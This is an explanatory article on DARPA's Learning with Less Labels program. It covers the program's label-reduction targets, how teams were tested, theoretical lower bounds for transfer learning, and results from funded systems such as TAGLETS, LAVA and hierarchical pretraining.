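# DARPA's Learning with Less Labels program and the effort to train AI from far fewer labeled examples

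## What DARPA asked for in 2018

Learning with Less Labels (LwLL) was a research program announced in July 2018 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted to cut the number of human-labeled examples needed to train a machine learning model by a factor of a million, and the number needed to adapt an existing model to new conditions to about a hundred. It funded university and company teams to build systems that could do this and to work out mathematically how low the numbers could go. The program has since ended, and its page on the agency's website, DARPA's *LwLL*, now uses the name Learning with Less Labeling.

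### How a model learns from labels

Suppose an analyst wants software that can recognize a new kind of vehicle in photographs. The usual method is supervised learning. People gather photographs of the new vehicle and of other things, and give each one a *label*, which is the correct answer ("new vehicle", "truck", "tank"). A training program then runs the photographs through a model, typically a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and adjusts those numbers to move the model's output a little closer to each label. After many passes, the model will usually give the right answer for photographs that nobody has labeled.

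Recognizing the new vehicle is the *target task*, the one for which the analyst needs a model but has few labels. Researchers often count labels in *shots*, where one shot is one labeled example per class, so 5-shot learning with three classes uses fifteen labels. Testers may also set a *label budget*, the total number of labels a system may use before they score it.

Other data can make up for some of the missing labels. The analyst may have a colleague's old collection of labeled cars and trucks, which counts as *auxiliary data*. The analyst can also start from a model already trained on a large general dataset (*pretraining*) and train it further on the handful of vehicle photographs (*fine-tuning*). Reusing what a model learned on one dataset or task for another is called *transfer learning*. Pretraining does not always require labels. In *self-supervised learning*, the model trains on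 a task made from the data itself, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph. Researchers now call a pretrained model a *foundation model* if it is large and general enough to handle many tasks with few or no further labels, but they adopted that term only after LwLL had started.

The analyst probably also has thousands of unlabeled photographs from the same cameras. *Semi-supervised learning* uses these together with the few labeled ones. A common method is to have the partly trained model predict the missing labels, then train it on those predictions as if they were correct. These predictions are called *pseudo-labels*, and the danger is that the model trains on its own mistakes. In *active learning*, the algorithm picks the photographs whose labels are likely to improve the model most, and a person labels only those.

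A good vehicle classifier can fail when winter comes or when the photographs come from a different camera. The cause is *domain shift*, a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it meets in use. The usual remedy in 2018 was to label more photographs.

### DARPA's case against labels

DARPA published a funding announcement, *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)*, on August 6, 2018. Deep neural networks had become the most accurate method for translation, speech recognition and object recognition, but according to the agency they typically needed a billion to ten billion labeled examples to perform well. Companies could afford large labeled datasets because they hired crowds of people online to label the data.

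The best-known product of such a crowd is ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, voted on whether each candidate picture showed, say, a Burmese cat. The organizers had at least ten people vote on an initial sample from each category to learn how much agreement that category required, and accepted an image only after a convincing majority. To record an object's position, one worker drew a box around it, another checked the box, and a third checked that every object had one. An army cannot put its surveillance photographs through that process. DARPA wrote that labeling proprietary or sensitive data can cost 100 times as much and take 50 times as long, but gave no source for either figure.

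Domain shift meant that labeling had to be repeated. In a press release the month before, *Reducing the Data Demands of Smart Machines* (2018), DARPA gave the example of a speech recognition system that may need retraining on an entirely new dataset if the room's acoustics or the microphone's sensors change. The agency claimed that, for many problems, adapting a model took almost as many labels as building it.

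### The goals and the rules

The announcement set two goals for the learning systems: to cut the number of labels needed to build a model "from scratch" by at least a factor of a million, and to adapt a model to a new environment with hundreds of labels. In a separate technical area, DARPA asked for proofs of the minimum number of labels a given problem requires.

The rules restricted labels but let a system use any amount of unlabeled data and select which examples a person should label. It could also use public datasets, labeled or not, and models that others had trained on them, provided that DARPA had approved those datasets before the test. To help, the agency promised the teams a collection of at least 400 machine learning problems with associated models.

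"From scratch" is therefore a loose description. A team could start with a network pretrained on somebody else's labels, and the rules appear not to have counted those labels against it. The approval step was important because a test on ImageNet would have been worthless if the model had already been trained on ImageNet's labels.

Given a new dataset, the system had to decide without human help which examples to have labeled, which existing data or models to borrow from, and how to build the final model. It could generate artificial data, but the team could not add labels by hand. An engineer working on a vehicle classifier, for example, could not look at the photographs, notice that they resembled a satellite dataset, and pick a pretrained network to match.

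### The targets

DARPA listed its goals in a table of target scores, each to be reached with a given number of labels. Phase 1 covered only images; video and translation came in Phase 2.

| Task and benchmark | Required score | Phase 1 labels, training | Phase 1 labels, adapting | Phase 2 labels, training | Phase 2 labels, adapting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection (ImageNet) | 80% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
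| Object classification (ImageNet) | 97% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Activity recognition (TRECVID event detection) | 41% | none set | none set | 1,000 | 100 |
| Machine translation (OpenMT) | 47% | none set | none set | 1,000 | 100 |

The benchmarks in the table are for training; DARPA had not yet chosen the datasets for adaptation. Classification means naming the object in a picture, while detection means finding every object of interest and drawing a box around it. Activity recognition means identifying an event in a video. The translation score is BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of a machine translation matches that of a human one. The announcement lists mean average precision, or mAP, as the metric for the other three tasks.

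That cannot be quite right for classification. Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard measure for detection. A detector gives a confidence score to every box it proposes. As the confidence threshold falls, the detector finds more of the real objects (higher recall), but usually a larger share of its boxes are wrong (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The ImageNet competition scored classification by top-5 accuracy instead. Most of its pictures contain several things but have only one label, so Russakovsky and colleagues let each system make five guesses and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label.

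The 97% closely matches the best top-5 accuracy of the time. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, reported a winning top-5 error of 3.0% in 2016 and 2.3% in 2017. First-guess accuracy was much lower. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), which describes the 2017 winning team's method, reports a first-guess error of 18.68% on ImageNet's validation images for the team's strongest single model, or about 81% accuracy. So DARPA was almost certainly asking for the top-5 accuracy of the 2016 winner, with far fewer labels.

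DARPA's 80% target for object detection was higher than any score in the ImageNet competition on still images, where entrants could use all the labels. In the 2017 results, the best score was 73% and the runner-up's was 66%. Only the contest for detecting objects in video, which had 30 classes instead of 200, had produced a score above 80%. Elsewhere, the announcement asks for "minimal performance loss" against the state of the art, which is much easier than beating it by seven points.

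### Was it really a millionfold cut?

ImageNet's classification task has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with one label per image. The Phase 1 target of a million labels is 78% of that total. DARPA described the Phase 1 objective as a thousandfold reduction, but a team could have met this target by discarding about a fifth of the training images, training on the rest, and matching the 2016 winner's performance.

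The final target of 1,000 labels is much harder, because it cuts the number of labels by a factor of about 1,280, to an average of one per class. The task is even harder than that average suggests, since a system requesting labels does not know in advance which class each picture belongs to. If it picked 1,000 pictures at random from 1,000 equally common classes, it would on average miss 37% of the classes. A model with no other knowledge of those classes could not name them, which would limit its accuracy to about 63%. To reach 97%, the system would have to spread its requests cleverly over the unlabeled pictures or use knowledge from other data, and most likely both.

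For detection, Russakovsky and colleagues counted 200 classes, 456,567 training images and 478,807 labeled boxes. The Phase 1 target of 100,000 labels is about a fifth of the boxes, and the final target of 100 labels is half the number of classes. The table does not define a label. If it means one box, at least 100 classes never get one, and a system that scores zero on those classes cannot exceed an mAP of 50%, well short of the 80% DARPA asked for. The target is slightly more plausible if a label means one image with every object marked. The validation images have 2.8 marked objects each on average, so 100 of them would hold about 280 boxes, enough in principle to cover the 200 classes if the system chose the images almost perfectly. On either reading, a system could hardly reach the target without having learned about most of the classes somewhere else.

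The millionfold reduction works only if one starts from the billion examples in DARPA's opening argument, because a billion divided by a million is 1,000, the final classification target. The Phase 1 target is likewise a thousandfold cut from a billion. But the 2017 winner of the ImageNet competition reached 97% with the 1.28 million labeled images that the organizers provided, and all of ImageNet, including the parts outside the competition, held about 14 million in 2014. A billion may be a fair figure for translation if every word counts as an example, though DARPA did not explain how it was counting. On the image benchmarks it chose, DARPA was asking for a reduction of between one thousand and five thousand times, which was still extremely ambitious for 2018.

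Wade Shen, the DARPA program manager who started LwLL, made a bolder claim in the July press release, saying that a system that takes a million images to train today "would require just one image in the future". This applies the millionfold ratio to a dataset the size of ImageNet, which makes no sense because one labeled image cannot teach a model to tell 1,000 classes apart. In the table it published less than a month later, DARPA asked for a thousand labels. Shen's other figure, about 100 labels to adapt a system instead of millions, agrees with the table.

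### AI Next and the schedule

On September 7, 2018, a month after the call for proposals, DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. DARPA (2018) divided the history of AI into waves. The first relied on rules written by hand, and the second on statistical learning from large amounts of data. The campaign was meant to bring about a third, in which machines adapt to context. Walker said current systems had to be trained for every eventuality, which he called "not only costly, but ultimately impossible".

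The campaign included about 50 new and existing programs, according to DARPA's *AI Next*. The agency's pages on the campaign do not name LwLL, but the longer one, *AI Next Campaign*, includes research "to drastically reduce requirements for labeled training data". It lists that research under high-performance AI, along with chips that use less electricity, and puts common sense and explanation under next-generation AI. The placement suits LwLL, which aimed to reduce the labeled data that statistical learning needs rather than to pursue the more speculative hopes for the third wave.

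In its March 2019 budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), DARPA listed $6.25 million for LwLL in fiscal year 2019 and asked for $14.5 million for 2020, together about 1% of the sum announced for AI Next. The document traces the idea for LwLL to an earlier program, Data-Driven Discovery of Models, where the shortage of labels had been a practical obstacle.

DARPA planned for 36 months of work in two 18-month phases, with tests every year and at the end of each phase. A September 2018 amendment to *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)* moved the proposal deadline from October to November 2 and allowed a single proposal to cover both the systems and the theory. Teams started work in 2019. That November, the University of British Columbia announced its three-year, $1.3 million share of a contract led by Charles River Analytics in *DARPA awards LWLL contract to UBC's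 Department of Computer Science*. By then Bruce Draper had replaced Shen as program manager. In March 2023, the Pentagon's office for operational testing still listed Draper as project lead and gave the same millionfold goal in DOT&E's *LwLL* (2023). A three-year program that started in 2019 would have ended in 2022, so either the program ran past its original schedule or the listing was out of date.

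## How the program tested its teams and studied the limits of learning

In 2018, DARPA promised yearly tests but gave few details of how they would run. *LEARN Framework* describes them more fully. It is the documentation for Label-Efficient Active Resilient Networks (LEARN), a system that the software company Kitware built with DARPA funding and prepared for the LwLL evaluations.

### One task from start to finish

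Each team submitted its packaged code and specified how many graphics processors it wanted and which kinds of problem the system should attempt. During the test, the system ran without the team's involvement, requesting the details of each task and the labels from a server run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

A task usually has two stages. In the base stage the system learns a first target dataset, and in the adaptation stage it moves on to a second. Each task has a list of permitted source datasets, such as ImageNet. In the adaptation stage the system may also reuse data from the base stage. LEARN looks for the source dataset most similar to the target and starts from a model trained on it.

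The system then receives seed labels, one for each class. It trains on them, predicts the labels of a test set, and gets a score. The label budget then rises, and the system chooses more images, requests their labels from the server, retrains, and gets another score. This cycle repeats until the system has used up the last budget.

Kitware's documentation includes a sample task for practice runs, which is not from an official test. Its base stage uses overhead images with two classes, swimming pools and cars. The adaptation stage uses xView, a set of aerial images with 60 object classes.

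| Stage | Dataset | Classes | Total labels at each scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Pools and cars | 2 | 2, 22, 50, 113 |
| Adaptation | xView | 60 | 60, 87, 128, 188, 275, 403, 591 |

The first score in the base stage comes after one label per class, or two in all. The second comes after eleven per class, or 22 in all. After that, the budget sets only the total number of labels, and the system can divide them between the classes in any proportion. The permitted sources are ImageNet and COCO, another large collection of labeled photographs.

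In the adaptation stage, each label budget is about 1.47 times the one before. Equal ratios make sense because 30 extra labels matter much more to a system that has 60 than to one that has 500. Even the largest budget averages fewer than ten labels per class, while the full xView dataset has over a million labeled objects, according to *LEARN* (Ravichandran, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same system.

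"Adaptation" is a slightly misleading name for this example, which is closer to learning a new task than to recognizing the same vehicles in winter. Both datasets show the ground from above, so the viewpoint hardly changes, but the system first learns to distinguish pools from cars and then has to distinguish pickup trucks from utility trucks. Ravichandran and colleagues also ran tasks that fit the name better, such as moving from clip art to sketches of the same 345 kinds of object.

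Kitware's instructions also let a system train on the test images without their labels. This is realistic for an analyst sorting a fixed archive, but less so for someone who needs to classify future photographs.

### What a rising budget measures

Research papers on few-shot learning often report a single figure, such as accuracy after five labels per class. A series of scores, taken as labels are added, gives more information. The first score depends mostly on what the system learned beforehand, since two labels cannot teach it much about cars, and later scores show how much it gains from each new batch. A system with an excellent pretrained model and a poor learning method would start high and then barely improve, yet its 5-shot score could match that of a system that started low and was improving quickly.

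The ranking of two methods can also change with the number of labels. Ravichandran and colleagues found that, on a collection of short videos of human activities, X-CLIP beat TimeSformer by 84% to 80% with one label per class but fell slightly behind with two. Testing with only one number of labels would have missed this reversal.

The design also tested techniques together, since an LwLL system could use transfer learning, semi-supervised learning and active learning in one run. Bilmes, Du and colleagues (2023) pointed out that getting the most from few labels often requires combining these techniques, which existing benchmarks did not capture.

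However, the score covers the whole system. If one team's curve rises faster than another's, that team may have chosen better images to label, started from a better source model or used a better training method, and the curve alone doesn't show which. LEARN picks images at random by default, so its curves in that setting don't reflect any skill at choosing which images to label.

### The case for learning curves

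In *Rapid Learning in Machines*, three researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, criticized the terms "one-shot" and "few-shot" learning (Haugh, Langley and Shapiro, 2021). They argued that the terms describe a training regime: the experimenter supplies a certain number of examples per class and then measures accuracy. The terms do not indicate how fast the system learns, though an outsider could easily take "one-shot learning" to mean that one example is enough.

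Their counterexample is the nearest-neighbor method, one of the oldest in machine learning. It stores every training example and gives a new item the label of the most similar stored example. It can be trained on one example per class and learns something from each, but it will be accurate only on very easy tasks. The number of examples needed depends on the task. If a class has several distinct subtypes, for instance, the system needs at least one example of each.

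Haugh and colleagues wanted researchers to report learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training examples. A curve shows how well a system performs at first, how quickly it improves and where it levels off. They also wanted experiments that vary the task's difficulty, for instance by adding noise or irrelevant features, and that identify which part of a system makes it succeed. They complained that papers on few-shot learning often don't make clear how much prior experience a system has had.

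The LwLL tests meet the main demand. Scores at 2, 22, 50 and 113 labels form a coarse learning curve, and the list of permitted datasets limits prior experience, although it does not count the labels in those datasets. But a curve can level off far beyond the last budget, as it surely does for xView, where the last budget was 591 labels. The start of the curve is also unreliable, because a result from two labels depends heavily on which two pictures are labeled, so it would be worth repeating the run with different seeds. DARPA's own targets were pass-or-fail at single points, such as 97% at 1,000 labels.

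The tests were less useful for explaining the results. They compared complete systems, and they changed the dataset between stages but did not vary noise or difficulty in a controlled way. Haugh and colleagues called such contests "bake offs" and thought they often show which system won but not why.

### How few labels can suffice?

Besides measuring what each system achieved, DARPA wanted to know the best that any system could achieve, so it had asked for proofs of the minimum number of labels needed. At each annual evaluation, the theorists were also to estimate the best possible performance on the test problems. Suppose a system is stuck at 70% accuracy with 100 labels. If a proof showed that no system could exceed 72% with that many labels, the team would need more labels to improve much, because a better algorithm could add at most two percentage points. DARPA planned to judge this work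 by the number and quality of published papers and by the tightness of the bounds, meaning how close the proven limits come to what is achievable.

*Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues, 2020) presents one such result, produced with LwLL funding. It covers a source task with many labeled examples (n_S *source samples*) and a target task with few (n_T *target samples*).

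In their simplest model, an input is a list of d numbers and its label is a list of k numbers. The true rule multiplies the input by a table of weights, W_S for the source task and W_T for the target, and adds random noise of variance σ² to each of the k outputs. The learner has to estimate W_T. Its error is the squared difference between predicted and actual labels, summed over the k outputs and averaged over new target examples.

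The *transfer distance* measures how different the two tasks are. It is defined as ‖Σ_T^½ (W_S − W_T)ᵀ‖_F, where Σ_T is the covariance matrix of the target inputs and the subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two tasks' weights. The squared distance is the extra error from using a perfect source model on the target task without changing it.

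Now suppose the learner knows only that the distance is at most Δ. We pick a learning algorithm, and an adversary picks the pair of tasks, within that distance, on which the algorithm does worst. The *minimax risk* is the smallest worst-case error that any algorithm can achieve in this game. Mousavi Kalan and colleagues proved that for the linear model it is at least kσ² + B. The first term is noise, which nobody can predict. The second depends on Δ:

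| Transfer distance | B | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large: Δ ≥ √(0.69 σ²D / n_T) | σ²D / (256 n_T) | Δ = 10: B = 0.47 |
| Moderate: between the other two | (Δ²/100) × (1 − 0.8 n_T Δ² / (σ²D)) | Δ = 5: B = 0.21 |
| Small: Δ < (1/45) √(σ²D / (r_S n_S + n_T)) | Δ²/1000 + 0.006 σ²D / (r_S n_S + n_T) | Δ = 0.01: B = 0.018 |

D is the rank of Σ_T times k, minus one, which is roughly the number of weights to learn. The theorem requires D to be at least 20. The factor r_S is the largest ratio, in any direction, between the variance of the source inputs and that of the target inputs. When the tasks are nearly identical, one source sample is worth r_S target samples.

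The examples use the settings of one of the paper's simulations, with d = 200, k = 30, σ² = 1, r_S = 2 and 50 target samples, so D is 5,999. They also assume 1,000 source samples. The noise term is 30, so at Δ = 10 no algorithm can guarantee an error below 30.47.

At that distance, n_S does not appear in the formula. The bound on B is 0.47 with either a thousand or a billion source samples, but doubling the target samples to 100 halves it. At Δ = 0.01, source samples count fully, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the bound from 0.018 to 0.0018. This benefit is limited because the small-distance range shrinks as n_S grows. With 100,000 source samples, the range ends at about 0.004, so a distance of 0.01 becomes moderate and n_S drops out of the formula. Unless the two tasks are exactly the same, source labels eventually stop lowering the bound, and only more target labels can lower it further.

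The theorem is relevant to the program's rules, which allowed vast amounts of auxiliary data but very few target labels. In the researchers' simulations, adding source samples kept reducing the error when the tasks were close but soon stopped helping when they were far apart, which is consistent with the theorem.

The researchers also tried the distance on real photographs. Starting from a network trained to recognize cat breeds, they measured distances of 11.6 to dog breeds, 12.4 to big cats, 13.5 to butterflies and 16.4 to airplanes, which is the order most people would guess. When they used the cat network without any target labels, the error mostly rose with the distance. Dogs were the exception, which they attributed to noisier data. However, they measured all the distances on features from a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, the collection the photographs came from.

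### The gap between the proofs and practice

The theorem covers linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer, where only one of the two layers of weights is learned. It gives no figure for a deep network adapting to xView. The transfer distance is also hard to compute when labels are scarce. To compute it for the photographs, the researchers first trained a model on the full labeled target dataset, which a team with 50 labels cannot do.

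The constants are also loose. In the example with Δ = 10, the 50 target inputs cover at most 50 of the 200 input dimensions. If the difference between the tasks is spread evenly over all 200, the target data contain no information on three quarters of it. Even an algorithm that knew the source weights exactly would then have an extra error of at least 75, but the theorem guarantees only 0.47. The formula also falls by a factor of about 1,200 as Δ crosses from small to moderate, whereas the real minimum cannot fall as Δ grows, because a larger Δ only gives the adversary more tasks to choose from.

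Haugh and colleagues had a different complaint about theory, which was that formal analyses typically predict learning that is orders of magnitude slower than what people observe. One likely reason is that these analyses often cover the worst case, while real data, such as satellite photographs, are not chosen to make learning hard. A bound can therefore be too weak for the worst task and still too pessimistic for an ordinary one, and in either case DARPA could not have used it to predict scores.

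Other theorists have worked on the same trade-off. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, described the gap between tasks with quantities they called transfer exponents. They found that the best achievable rate is akin to ignoring either the source data or the target data, if one knows enough about the two distributions to choose. They also showed that a learner can make a minimax-optimal choice of which data to pay for without first estimating how far apart the tasks are. *Help Me Help You* (2024) gives a regression result of similar form, with a lower bound proportional to the smaller of two terms. The first term shrinks as the number of target samples grows. The second shrinks as the number of source samples grows, but is larger when the source data are less often informative.

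In *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved upper bounds on the error of a good method. They started from the classical result that, when learning from m target samples without transfer, the error shrinks at least as fast as m^(−p/(2p+d)), where d is the number of input dimensions and p is the number of times the ideal prediction function can be differentiated, a measure of its smoothness. With transfer and at least three input dimensions, they obtained a rate of m^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)), where α is the smoothness of the input distributions. In high dimensions, transfer has the better rate if α + 1 is greater than p.

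Suppose the data has 100 dimensions, which is very few for an image, with p = 1 and α = 9. Halving the guaranteed error takes 2^102 times as many samples without transfer, a number with 31 digits, and about 3,600 times as many with transfer. The improvement is enormous, but the increase is still too large to be practical, and real systems do far better. Haugh and colleagues were referring to this slowness.

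The proof splits the transfer into two maps, one from target inputs to source inputs and one from the source model's outputs to target labels. The slow rate comes entirely from the first map, which involves only the inputs. The second is one-dimensional, and its error halves with four times as many samples. This is encouraging because it suggests that unlabeled images could be used to learn the first map, with labels needed only for the second, easier one. But the theorem assumes that the source task is already solved and that two such maps connect it perfectly to the target. Mousavi Kalan and colleagues allowed for tasks that differ in ways no amount of source data can make up for.

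Cao and colleagues also ran experiments that show how many target labels transfer can save, though they do not test the exponents. They trained networks to detect retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants, with and without pretraining on a related disease in people with diabetes. With 584 infant images, the pretrained network was 91% accurate and caught 84% of cases. The network without pretraining had ten times as many images but caught 78% of cases and was 81% accurate, only slightly better than the 76% accuracy of calling every infant healthy. Transfer saved only target labels, since the dataset for the diabetic disease had 36,126 images with diagnoses.

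## What the funded teams built and how well it worked

Several LwLL teams tried to have a system learn much of what it needed from the target task's unlabeled images and use labels only for the rest. Others tried to reuse existing labels or use cheaper ones. The teams published their results between 2020 and 2024.

### More pretraining, on more similar images

In 2021 the usual way to train an image classifier on little data was to download a model pretrained on ImageNet, even if the target images were X-rays or sketches. Reed, Yue and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining Improves Self-Supervised Pretraining*, proposed adding further rounds of pretraining on images more and more like the target's. They called this hierarchical pretraining. For sketches, it works like this:

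1. Start from a model that has trained on ImageNet with self-supervised learning.
2. Continue the same training on a related dataset, in this case clip art. This step is optional.
3. Continue it on the unlabeled sketches.
4. Fine-tune the model on the sketches that have labels.

The researchers compared hierarchical pretraining with using the ImageNet model directly and with pretraining only on the target images, across 16 datasets that included X-rays, aerial images and street scenes. With 1,000 labels for fine-tuning, hierarchical pretraining did best on all but one, a collection of quick black-and-white doodles. It usually needed only 5,000 training steps on the target images, while pretraining from scratch could take 400,000. However, the way they chose the related dataset in step 2 would be hard to copy with few labels, because they tried each candidate briefly and checked it with a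 classifier trained on the target's labels.

They also ran an experiment that closely resembles an LwLL adaptation task. The system had roughly 100,000 labeled photographs of 345 kinds of object and had to recognize the same kinds in clip art or sketches as its label budget rose. They adapted it with minimax entropy (MME), a method from 2019. MME keeps a prototype for each class, a typical position in the model's internal representation, and assigns a picture to the class whose prototype is most similar. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. MME moves the prototypes to make predictions on the unlabeled clip art as uncertain as possible, which pulls the prototypes away from the photographs and toward the clip art. At the same time, it adjusts the representation to make those predictions as certain as possible, which gathers the clip art into clusters around the prototypes.

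The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without hierarchical pretraining (HPT), at five of the seven budgets.

| Target labels | Per class | Clip art, MME | Clip art, MME + HPT | Sketches, MME | Sketches, MME + HPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 345 | 1 | 49.7 | 57.2 | 41.4 | 50.2 |
| 5,470 | 16 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| 7,883 | 22 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| 11,362 | 32 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
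| 23,603 | 68 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 64.9 |

On clip art, the advantage of hierarchical pretraining shrinks from more than seven points with one label per class to about one point with 68. With this pretraining, 5,470 clip art labels work as well as 7,883 without it, a reduction of about 30%. The reduction is larger for sketches, where 11,362 labels with the pretraining do slightly better than 23,603 without it.

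The method probably saves even more labels at the smallest budget. MME alone would need between 345 and 3,795 labels to reach 57.2% on clip art. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 1,600, almost five times the smallest budget of 345. That saving is useful, but DARPA wanted a millionfold reduction. But both versions could also learn from the labeled photographs, so the table shows only what the extra pretraining adds to a method that already needed few target labels.

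The paper's acknowledgments mention the Department of Defense but not LwLL, though Kitware lists both hierarchical pretraining and MME among LEARN's algorithms. Ravichandran and colleagues ran MME in LEARN, moving from photographs to clip art and then to sketches. On sketches, it scored 46.6% with one label per class, 55.8% with ten and 59.8% with all the labels.

The LEARN team concluded that their few-shot models reach at least 79% of the accuracy they get from full data. That ratio can make a method look better than it is, because a method that levels off early gets close to its full-data accuracy with few labels. Reed and colleagues had already reached 64.9% on sketches with about half of the available labels. The claim also fails for DETReg, one of LEARN's detectors. Its mAP for finding swimming pools and cars was 0.22 with one label per class, 0.66 with ten, and 0.90 with full data,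 so ten labels per class gave 73% of the full-data score.

### Finding the right old labels

TAGLETS, developed mainly at Brown University, tries to get more out of existing labels. Piriyakulkij, Menghini and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *TAGLETS* that ordinary transfer learning pretrains on a large labeled dataset and then ignores which parts of it most resemble the target task. The paper credits a DARPA and Air Force Research Laboratory agreement but doesn't name LwLL. The same laboratory administered LwLL contracts, and the system's design suits the program's rules, so TAGLETS was very probably part of the program.

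TAGLETS organizes its auxiliary data with a knowledge graph, a network of concepts linked by their relations. The researchers used ConceptNet, an existing graph of everyday knowledge, and attached the images of ImageNet-21k, the full version of ImageNet, to the matching concepts. If the target class is "plastic", the system finds the closest concepts, such as cling film, plastic bag and cellophane, and retrieves a fixed number of labeled images of each. The search compares concepts rather than pictures, so it is fast and works equally well if the target images are drawings.

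Four modules then train separately:

- The transfer module fine-tunes a pretrained model on the retrieved images and then on the target's labeled examples.
- The multi-task module trains on both sets at once.
- The FixMatch module starts from a model fine-tuned on the retrieved images, and gives pseudo-labels to the target's unlabeled images. It keeps only the confident ones, and trains the model to give the same answer for an altered copy of the image.
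- The zero-shot module uses no target labels at all. It builds a classifier for each class from the position of that class in the knowledge graph.

TAGLETS averages the four modules' predictions for each unlabeled target image and uses the averages as pseudo-labels. It trains one final model on these and the true labels, so the user doesn't have to run four models.

The researchers compared TAGLETS with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning followed by pseudo-labeling, and two semi-supervised methods. In the results below, every method starts from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k's labels. Each cell gives the percent accuracy of TAGLETS, then of the best alternative.

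| Task | 1-shot | 5-shot | 20-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product pictures (65 classes) | 70.9 / 60.0 | 86.3 / 85.0 | 92.4 / 92.2 |
| Clip art (65 classes) | 47.0 / 31.7 | 67.6 / 64.8 | 78.6 / 80.0 |
| Groceries (42 classes) | 61.6 / 54.5 | 88.9 / 87.6 | not tested |
| Materials (10 classes) | 68.1 / 57.5 | 75.2 / 73.3 | 84.5 / 86.8 |

TAGLETS leads by 7 to 15 points with one label per class and by 1 to 3 points with five, but it has no lead with twenty.

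The researchers tested how much TAGLETS's accuracy depends on closely related images by removing each target class and its subtypes from the auxiliary data. A harsher second test also removed the parent category and everything under it. Both tests started from a weaker model, pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 competition classes. One-shot accuracy on groceries fell from 51.8% to 46.3% in the first test and 37.7% in the second. On product pictures it fell from 67.6% to 65.3% and then 57.3%, while on materials it barely changed. Even in the harsher test, TAGLETS beat the alternatives that started from the same model. But the removal was incomplete, because the starting model and the zero-shot module had already learned from ImageNet's labels.

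In the one-shot test on product pictures, ImageNet-21k's 14 million or so images gave the system about 215,000 stored labels for each of the 65 new ones. LwLL's rules allowed this, and an analyst might reasonably count only the new labels. The old labels help most when they cover something similar, which is less likely for a new military vehicle than for groceries. Even for groceries, ConceptNet had no entry for "oatghurt", so the researchers added one by hand and linked it to yoghurt, carton and oat milk, which nobody could have done during an LwLL test.

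### Better guesses from unlabeled images

In *LAVA*, Nassar, Hayat and colleagues (2022) argued that pretraining labels can also do harm. A model trained to separate ImageNet's classes may confuse a new object with one of them because of a superficial resemblance, or ignore the difference between a drawing and a photograph. Their system, built at Monash University and the University of Adelaide with LwLL funding, therefore starts much like hierarchical pretraining. It trains on ImageNet's images without their labels, using a self-supervised method called DINO, and then on the unlabeled target images.

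LAVA uses ImageNet's labels only to learn how pictures relate to the meanings of their class names. A language model converts each name into a list of numbers, giving similar names such as "bus" and "school bus" similar lists. A small extra network then learns to place each picture near its own class name and away from the others. This gives the system a starting point for a class it has never seen, provided the name resembles one it knows.

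The last ingredient is a better way to make pseudo-labels. LAVA trains two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. The teacher predicts a class for an unlabeled picture, and the student learns to match it. Like many systems, LAVA shows the two copies different random crops of the picture. If the picture contains several objects, the teacher may get a lamp while the student gets a chair, so the teacher's prediction may not fit the student's crop. LAVA uses two large and six small crops and averages the training signal over many pairs, so one bad pair matters less. Another project, USC ISI's *Combined Representations for Adept Learning (CORAL)*, worked on the same weakness by giving some pseudo-labels more weight than others.

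With two labels per class on DomainNet clip art, LAVA scored 38.5% when it started from a model pretrained on ImageNet's labels and 48.7% when it started from the self-supervised one. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that most of this benefit came from training on the clip art itself, as in hierarchical pretraining, rather than from leaving out ImageNet's labels. The researchers classified clip art by its nearest labeled neighbors, using each pretrained model without further training. The model pretrained with ImageNet's labels scored 22.5%, and the one pretrained without them scored 15.2%. After self-supervised training on the unlabeled clip art, the score rose to 40.4%. On ordinary photographs, which look like ImageNet's, the supervised start was better with eight labels per class (75.4% against 72.2%).

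The crops also seem to have mattered. A similar teacher-student system without them scored 25.8% on sketches with two labels per class, compared with 39.1% for LAVA. The class names never added more than 0.7 points on DomainNet.

On ImageNet itself, LAVA reached 69.3% with 1% of the labels and 76.4% with 10%. The best earlier method, PAWS, scored 68.9% and 75.2% with the same type of network.

### Cheaper labels for detection

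Segmentation is like detection, but it marks each object's exact outline instead of drawing a box around it. *UniT* (Khandelwal, Goyal and Sigal, 2020), an LwLL-funded paper from the University of British Columbia, cites timings of about 240 seconds per image to draw the outlines and about 20 seconds to name the objects.

Their system, UniT, needs boxes for only some classes. For the others, it can use image-level labels, which indicate that a photograph contains a motorbike but not where. It first trains a weak detector for every class from image-level labels. For classes that also have boxes, such as bicycles, it learns how to correct the weak detector's class predictions and box positions. It then applies a blend of those corrections to motorbikes, giving more weight to classes with similar names and appearance. If there are a few motorbike boxes, it fine-tunes on them. Segmentation works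 the same way, using what the system learned from the outlines of other classes.

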